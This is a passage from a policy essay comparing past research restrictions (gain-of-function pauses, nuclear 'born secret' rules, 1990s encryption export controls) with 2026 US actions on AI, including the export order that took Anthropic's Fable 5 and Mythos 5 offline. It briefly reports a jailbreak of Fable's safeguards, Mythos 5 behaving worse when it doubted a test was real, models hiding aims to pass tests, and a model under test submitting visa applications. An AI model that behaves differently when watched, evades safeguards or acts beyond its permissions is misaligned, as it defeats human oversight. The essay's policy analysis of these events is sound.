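Supporters of these restrictions point to how much could go wrong. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House called laboratory incidents the likely cause of both COVID-19 and the 1977 flu pandemic. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about COVID-19. The evidence for 1977 is good, because the virus closely matched strains from around 1950 and had probably come out of a freezer, perhaps for a vaccine trial. But nobody had enhanced that virus, so it is evidence that laboratories can start pandemics, not that gain-of-function research has done so.

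Opponents reply that the restrictions have mostly delayed useful work. They argue that altered viruses help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild ones and prepare vaccines. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that could prevent disease. Critics of the bird flu experiments doubt the benefits, because health agencies monitor too few animals to catch most dangerous strains early, and safer methods can answer many of the same questions.

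People who agree that no American gain-of-function experiment is known to have caused a pandemic can still disagree about the risk. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated it from the records of high-containment laboratories, where about two infections had occurred for every 1,000 laboratory-years. They assumed that each infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading widely, which gave roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did the work. Fouchier answered that his laboratory had far better safeguards and would cause such an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

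If the pause of 2014 to 2017 kept ten laboratories from doing such work for three years, it prevented 30 laboratory-years of research. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, the chance that this research would not have caused a pandemic was about 97 per cent. On Fouchier's estimate, it was almost exactly 100 per cent. Three years without a pandemic would therefore be nearly as likely under either estimate, and would hardly help us decide between them. Even if the ten laboratories worked for a century, the higher risk would leave a 37 per cent chance of no pandemic.

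The higher estimate could still justify the pause. A 3 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills two million people means 60,000 expected deaths, which few research programmes could outweigh. On Fouchier's estimate, the expected deaths are close to zero, and any useful result would outweigh them. The decision depends almost entirely on expert estimates that differed by a factor of several million and that no one can check against experience in time.

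The harm from delay is also hard to observe, because nobody can identify the treatments that suspended projects would have produced. It is easier to judge whether a restriction was too broad. The ten exemptions after 2014 and the tuberculosis suspensions of 2025 are good evidence that officials twice stopped work that had little to do with the danger they feared. Defining the restricted work more narrowly would have reduced the harm with little loss of protection.

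### How far the comparison with AI goes

The case for pausing AI research resembles the case for pausing these experiments. The worst outcome would be irreversible, so waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late. Some researchers have again asked for limits on their own work. Few organisations can train frontier models, because training requires enormous computing power. Regulators could in principle control the supply of chips, as the NIH controlled grants.

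However, private companies fund most frontier AI, and several already earn billions of dollars from it. No agency could stop them by withholding a grant, so the AI moratoriums that members of Congress have proposed would need the force of law. Rival developers also work in more than one country. A biologist who waited in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery, but an AI company that waits alone could lose its customers and investors, and its government may fear losing a military advantage.

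A trained model is also easier to copy than a dangerous organism. It is a file, and anyone who obtains it can quickly make an exact copy and run it on rented computers. Once a developer has released the file, a government cannot retrieve it by banning it later. Organisms copy themselves, but making a dangerous one from a published description still takes skill and materials, and governments can put checks on the supply of those materials. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy by July 2027.

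The largest difference may be in how a moratorium could end. The NIH relaxed its guidelines after tests found that weakened bacteria were harmless. Unlike bacteria, AI models can sometimes tell a test from the outside world. In Anthropic's re-runs, Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse when it could still doubt that its surroundings were real. A model that hid its aims could instead look better in tests than it was, so good test results would be a weaker reason to lift a ban on AI research than the NIH had for relaxing its guidelines.

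## Atomic physics and cryptography: research made secret

Biologists who followed the NIH guidelines could still publish their findings. The United States has also tried to keep research itself secret, in both nuclear weapons and cryptography, and secrecy worked much better for nuclear weapons.

Nuclear secrecy began as self-censorship. After researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940, Glenn Seaborg's group sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. According to the science journal Inference, the details stayed unpublished until after the war. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, which prompted him to write to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme.

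### Secret from the moment it exists

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information is secret automatically and stays secret until an official acts to release it, whereas other information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Act called the protected information Restricted Data, and a new Act in 1954 kept the category. *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that Congress was continuing the strict controls of the wartime bomb project. According to the history, the two Acts are the only American statutes that have ever classified information. Other official secrets depend mainly on presidential orders.

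The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified. It does not depend on who produced the data, so if a student who has never seen a secret document works out how to design a bomb, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

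### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said his information was already public. The government asked a federal court to block the article, and in March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, this was one of the few times an American court has stopped a story before publication.

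Warren explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Building a hydrogen bomb takes advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists, so he did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail. In the late 1930s, for example, French physicists left an essential feature of chain reactions out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. The physicist Hans Bethe also swore that the public literature did not contain the design Morland described.

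Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Nobody could correct a nuclear war, which he might contribute to if he wrongly allowed the article. He called this a "disparity of risk". The argument resembles the case for pausing dangerous virus research and has the same weakness. Almost any restriction looks justified compared with a nuclear war, unless the judge also asks how much the restriction lowers the chance of one.

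In this case, it probably lowered the chance very little. During the dispute, a researcher for the defence found weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur who had pieced together much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded* recounts. No higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private citizen's ideas as born secret, so the rule is still law.

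Five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979. The clearest addition since then is North Korea, which probably tested one in 2017, and nobody has shown that Morland's article helped it. This fits Warren's observation about industry, since a country that understands the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are expensive to make and hard to hide. Governments have therefore been able to slow the spread of nuclear weapons even after much of the knowledge leaked.

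### Secrecy orders on inventions

Outside nuclear physics, the main American law for making private research secret is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When an inventor applies for a patent, the Patent Office shows the application to defence agencies if publishing it might harm national security. If the head of an agency thinks it would, the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. According to the Federal Register (2025), an order lasts up to a year, an agency can have it renewed repeatedly, and the inventor can petition for permission to disclose.

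*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that agencies had used this power with little supervision and that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. One order covered radar-absorbing tiles made by the company Conductron. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because destroying the scrap securely would have cost about $650,000, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until 1975.

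More secrecy orders are in force now than at the end of 1958, when there were 6,149. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patents, gives the most recent count, 6,543.

Most of these orders cover work that the government funded or did itself. Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order, and according to the same video there were only 18 in 2025. FAS (2018) describes these orders as constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private citizen's speech in advance. It also notes that most of the inventions seem to have military uses, but that nobody outside the government can be sure because the current criteria are secret. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much civilian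 research the Act suppresses. An inventor who publishes without seeking a patent can usually avoid an order.

### The National Security Agency and the professors

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, was largely a government subject until the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, employed many of the best people in the field. Then academics began to publish important work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can know the key that locks a message but only the recipient has the key that unlocks it. This lets strangers exchange secrets without first meeting to agree on a key.

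A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do this. Their method relies on multiplication being easier than factoring. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. If the factors are hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can find them in a useful time.

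The NSA first tried to influence research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of this research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF officials replied that they had checked and found no such directive covering research. One of the NSA officials said they would have to get a law passed. The House Committee on Government Operations later found no law or policy that supported the NSA's claim, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified.

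In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that researchers who discussed their work might be breaking the export laws. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. The NSA itself was responsible for two secrecy orders in 1978, one on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and the other on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three other inventors. Davida's work had already appeared in print, so the NSA had that order lifted, and its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called it a bureaucratic error. Inman had personally approved the scrambler order after his reviewers disagreed, because he preferred to "err on the side of national security". The NSA later withdrew that order too.

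In October 1978, Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director and asked academics for a dialogue. He argued that if American scholars published better ciphers, foreign governments would use them, and the NSA could no longer read their messages. He accepted that civilian cryptography also had benefits and that the government should bear the burden of proof for any restriction. But he would not give examples of the harm because they were secret, so the academics had to take his word that the danger was real.

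In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his research, because the NSA wanted to pay for them instead. Adleman refused NSA money. He worried that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

By then the NSA's general counsel, Davida and representatives of scientific societies were meeting as the Public Cryptography Study Group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for a paper to be changed or withheld, but authors could refuse. Davida dissented. Some authors took part, but the system worked only if everyone who handled a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone with a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

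### Export controls and the Bernstein case

The government had more power over exports. The State Department listed encryption equipment and software as munitions, so anyone who sent them abroad needed a licence. In the 1990s, companies could easily get a licence for mass-market software only if its encryption was weak, typically with keys no longer than 40 bits.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to find a 40-bit key in eight days. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken up to 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years, and a 128-bit key far longer than the age of the universe. The browser company Netscape offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to foreigners, but many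 Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to obtain.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment. She then held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants no proper way to challenge a refusal. The Justice Department had already warned the White House in 1978 that such rules raised serious First Amendment problems when applied to scientists' ideas, though the NSA's lawyers disagreed.

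A panel of appeal judges sided with Bernstein two to one in May 1999. The full court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. In January 2000, before that hearing, the government let companies export strong encryption in ordinary retail products after a single technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old restrictions.

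### Why the controls failed

The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but the controls were already failing for other reasons. *Scientific American* had described the MIT method to a general audience in August 1977, before the NSA had set up any review system. Researchers could also quickly turn a published idea into a working product. Davida told Congress in 1980 that theory and application often differ little in computer science, because a programmer with a microprocessor can turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. At the same hearing, Inman agreed that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas".

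Researchers abroad developed cryptography without American help. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had conceived of public-key cryptography by 1970, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the method that the MIT group discovered four years later. Britain kept this work secret until 1997, but the secrecy delayed public discovery by only a few years because outsiders found the same idea themselves. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 2000, the American government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

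Commercial demand probably did the most to end the controls. In the 1970s few people outside governments and banks needed encryption. Once customers were typing credit card numbers into websites, every online shop needed it, and American software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals who could offer stronger products. By then there was also a security case for supporting these firms, because weak encryption exposed Americans to criminals and foreign spies.

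The controls did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for about a decade, which presumably helped the NSA read foreign messages, though outsiders cannot tell how useful this was. The harm is easier to observe and lasted longer. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### What Marc Andreessen said he heard

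Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that Biden administration officials considered doing to AI what earlier governments had done to physics. He said this in December 2024 on a podcast from *The Free Press*, a publication in which he was a small investor. The interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, was partly about why he had backed Donald Trump.

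Andreessen said that he met officials in Washington that May and told them they could not restrict AI because its mathematics was already taught everywhere. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, so that "entire branches of physics basically went dark and didn't proceed", and that they would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if they decided they needed to. He said they also told him not to fund AI startups, because the government would let only a few cooperative companies thrive.

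His business partner Ben Horowitz supported the central claim but gave a narrower account of the same exchange in AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz said he told a White House official that restricting AI models amounted to outlawing mathematics. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s. This sounds like a claim, made during an argument, about what the government had the power to do. Andreessen's wording is also conditional, so neither man described a decision to classify anything.

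Neither account names the official. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) points out that nobody knows how the others in the room would recall the conversation. Andreessen had argued against AI regulation long before the meeting, and his firm had invested in AI startups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* doubts that he and Horowitz cared much about small companies, since Andreessen sits on Meta's board. These interests are good reasons to distrust the more dramatic details, but an official probably did cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent, since two people who were there agree on this.

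OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected another part of the story, the claim of a plan to leave AI to a few protected companies. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had attended other meetings with the administration and said he had never heard anything like it. But OpenAI would obviously have benefited from such a plan, and he did not address classification. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded "True" to a video of Andreessen in March 2026. Sacks had not worked for Biden, and he cited as evidence that some of Biden's AI staff had later joined Anthropic.

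No published memo, draft order or minutes confirm the exchange, and the administration's public policy was much milder. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests but did not stop any research. In July 2024, two months after the meeting, the Commerce Department advised against restricting models that anyone can download, for the time being. In January 2025 the administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published models, and Trump's officials withdrew it that May before companies had to comply. This record makes an actual plan to classify mathematics unlikely, but it does not disprove Andreessen's story, because officials can discuss ideas in private without writing them down.

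Horowitz's account of this history is only partly right. The government did hide weapons physics from outsiders, but the work continued in secret, and American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Horowitz also wondered whether secrecy explains why fundamental physics has progressed so slowly since then. It probably doesn't, because physicists developed the modern theory of particles in the 1960s and 1970s and published it openly. His claim that Soviet spies obtained the design of the first bomb despite the secrecy is better supported.

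### Could a government make AI research secret?

Secrecy works best when few people can do the research, the state pays for it, and outsiders would struggle to repeat it. Nuclear weapons research met all three conditions in the 1940s. Cryptography roughly met them until academics with computers took it up.

AI research only partly meets the first condition. A government could watch the few organisations that train frontier models, but thousands of researchers around the world work on the underlying methods, many with modest equipment, and most of the mathematics is already in textbooks.

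The second condition is almost completely unmet, since private companies pay for most frontier research. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order on classification barred officials from classifying private research that used no secret information unless the government acquired an ownership interest in it. Later orders have kept similar limits. A president could gain control through contracts, but Congress would probably need to pass something like the Atomic Energy Act to make AI methods born secret. Opponents would then raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open, and could cite Patel's ruling that code is speech.

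Whether rivals could rediscover the knowledge depends on what the government tried to hide. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produced comparable results. An idea that competitors can work out in months is a poor candidate for classification. A model's weights are a better one, because a rival would have to steal them or spend heavily on training its own model. The Trump administration also targeted finished models in 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of them, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

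Even successful secrecy would address only some of the fears about AI. It could keep a dangerous capability from a rival state or a criminal. It would do little to protect jobs, since a company can automate an office with a model whose design is secret. It could even increase the risk of an AI takeover, because classified research can continue at full speed while fewer outside scientists can check it for danger. Secrecy would reduce that risk only if it kept the number of developers small and the government then made those developers slow down.

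## The 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls, which it had once used to restrict encryption software, to two finished AI models. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the public could not use Fable again until 1 July. The order restricted only deployment, so Anthropic could still train and study models. Members of Congress who wanted to halt development had to propose new laws.

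### The model that changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early version found thousands of zero-day flaws, which a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. A company can use such a model to repair its own software, but criminals and foreign spy agencies can use it to break into other people's systems. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing.

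The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling President Biden's AI safety measures. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the administration was negotiating with the leading developers about their new models, and that the developers were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. Officials drafted an executive order that would let developers volunteer a model for up to 90 days of government review before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reported in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing and give China the lead.

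Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at cyber tasks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", and officials may help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence or other approval for developing or releasing an AI model.

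The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners normally get the model next, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If they have it to themselves for two weeks, the public waits 44 days. A 30-day review is still more manageable for officials than a 90-day one. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models to examine at any one time under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review.

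### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, it was the first Mythos-class model available to ordinary customers. It had extra safeguards to stop people from using it for attacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. Sacks says that the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

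At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and disputed the reasons for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

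The government relented in stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Bove (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by the next day.

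In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for current and future releases. It had also trained a better classifier, a program that screens what users ask of the model. The new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, which reduced the danger but did not remove it, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also monitors its customers for signs of attack, so the true risk is probably lower.

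### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

Export law can apply to a conversation inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives a controlled design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reported that the letter applied to any "foreign person" wherever located. A French student using Fable in Boston therefore needed a licence, just as a user in Paris did.

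Americans could still lawfully use the models, but the only safe way for Anthropic to comply was to switch them off for everyone. To serve only Americans, it would have had to know every user's nationality. Anthropic does not collect this information, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, and could hardly have gathered it in 90 minutes. A quick but imperfect check would not have solved the problem. If a model has 100 million users and half are foreign, a check that catches 99 per cent of foreign users still lets 500,000 through, and each could count as a violation of a law with criminal penalties.

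Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone, knew that Anthropic would have to shut it down completely, and used export controls because they were available. There is some evidence for this. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, which would have affected Americans too. But officials could have wanted a pause without working out how a nationality rule would affect a service of this size.

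The order directly affected research only by covering Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep some researchers from fixing the weakness the government was worried about. Lutnick exempted these employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that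 is essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The main objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had itself advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

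The government could respond that others can copy a model's abilities from its answers. In a process called distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

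Rozenshtein suggested a better argument, that some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That would match the government's concern more closely. However, Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole, even for a user who only wanted help with a letter.

He also used a rule about a few countries' spies to restrict every foreigner. Mayer Brown called this unprecedented, but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing a risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, objected on free-speech grounds. It argued that depriving people of the best AI threatens their rights without making them safer.

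Some lawyers also defended the order. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* described the case for it: export controls have always covered software and knowledge, and if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners the means to attack, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also explained that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that approval makes the letters quicker to issue but removes the officials most likely to notice a mistake.

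The critics have the stronger argument on the narrow question of remote access, because they can cite the department's own advice. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for the court to order. But he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, so the question could arise again.

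### Cyber misuse or a feud

The government said it feared that people would misuse Fable for hacking. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

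Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion and ran the comparison itself, although the support of so many security experts makes its account more credible. The comparison also doesn't rule out that a technique that gets Fable to find easy flaws could, with more work, get it to find hard ones that otherwise only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that did this, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

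Critics suspected a different motive. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparably capable models.

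The feud cannot fully explain the order. The first complaint came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little reason to damage it. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to hold back a new model. Officials ended the controls within three weeks, once they had a better filter and some promises. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank severely critical of the administration, conceded that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials were probably worried about hacking, and the feud may help explain why they ended the argument with an order.

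The order was not based on fears of job loss or AI takeover. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the administration's policy that week as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than on broader AI safety, and Executive Order 14409 concerns what people might do with a model's cyber abilities. One official told Axios that Fable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Stronger government defences would probably not resolve fears that a model might escape human control.

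The administration's later actions also suggest that takeover was not the concern. On 30 July, a month after the controls ended, Anthropic disclosed break-ins that would have given officials worried about loss of control a much better reason to act than they had in June. The administration asked the companies to police themselves and did not impose new export controls.

### A voluntary review that developers wait for

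OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model broadly.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor refuse a similar request and lose its newest product. The free-market R Street Institute, on the other side of politics, reached much the same view. It called the Fable directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process.

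OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. The federal government is a large customer of many developers, and OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider access. Two launches are also weak evidence of a pattern. The best evidence against de facto licensing would be a developer that released a model over officials' objections and faced no penalty. Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that kept a model on sale against the government's wishes, and it received the June letter. The government does not have to repeat such a threat often for other developers to take it seriously.

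Developers and the public also know little about what the review involves. At the start of August, the administration announced that it had finished the framework required by Executive Order 14409 but did not disclose the contents, according to a Fortune (2026) article on a letter of inquiry from five Democratic senators. Fortune (2026) asked about plans for publication and reported that only selected companies that might take part would learn the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

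There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If officials published it, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the government most. But these risks don't explain why the time limits, the grounds for refusal or the complaints procedure should also be secret.

### The White House accord

Trump responded to the summer's break-ins with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The name is confusing because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord is about today's frontier models, whether or not they exceed human ability.

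*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and ensure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. Because it covers training, the accord extends to research, unlike the June order, but it only asks companies to monitor their research and does not limit it.

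The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasted the reactions of Sacks and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had clashed over Fable. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

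The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told developers to report such incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

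On 3 December the six companies agreed to the first deadlines, with SpaceX now representing xAI's side. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them: each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is softer, since each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

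The pledges remain voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' findings. Each company will hire its own auditor, who will presumably judge it at first against standards that the company wrote. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether a good report reflects strong controls or low standards unless the companies publish their standards or agree on common ones. The companies have promised to meet regularly to work on common standards. They may take the deadlines in the pledges more seriously than they otherwise would, because they saw in June what the government could do to a company that refused a request.

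### Who should be able to block a release

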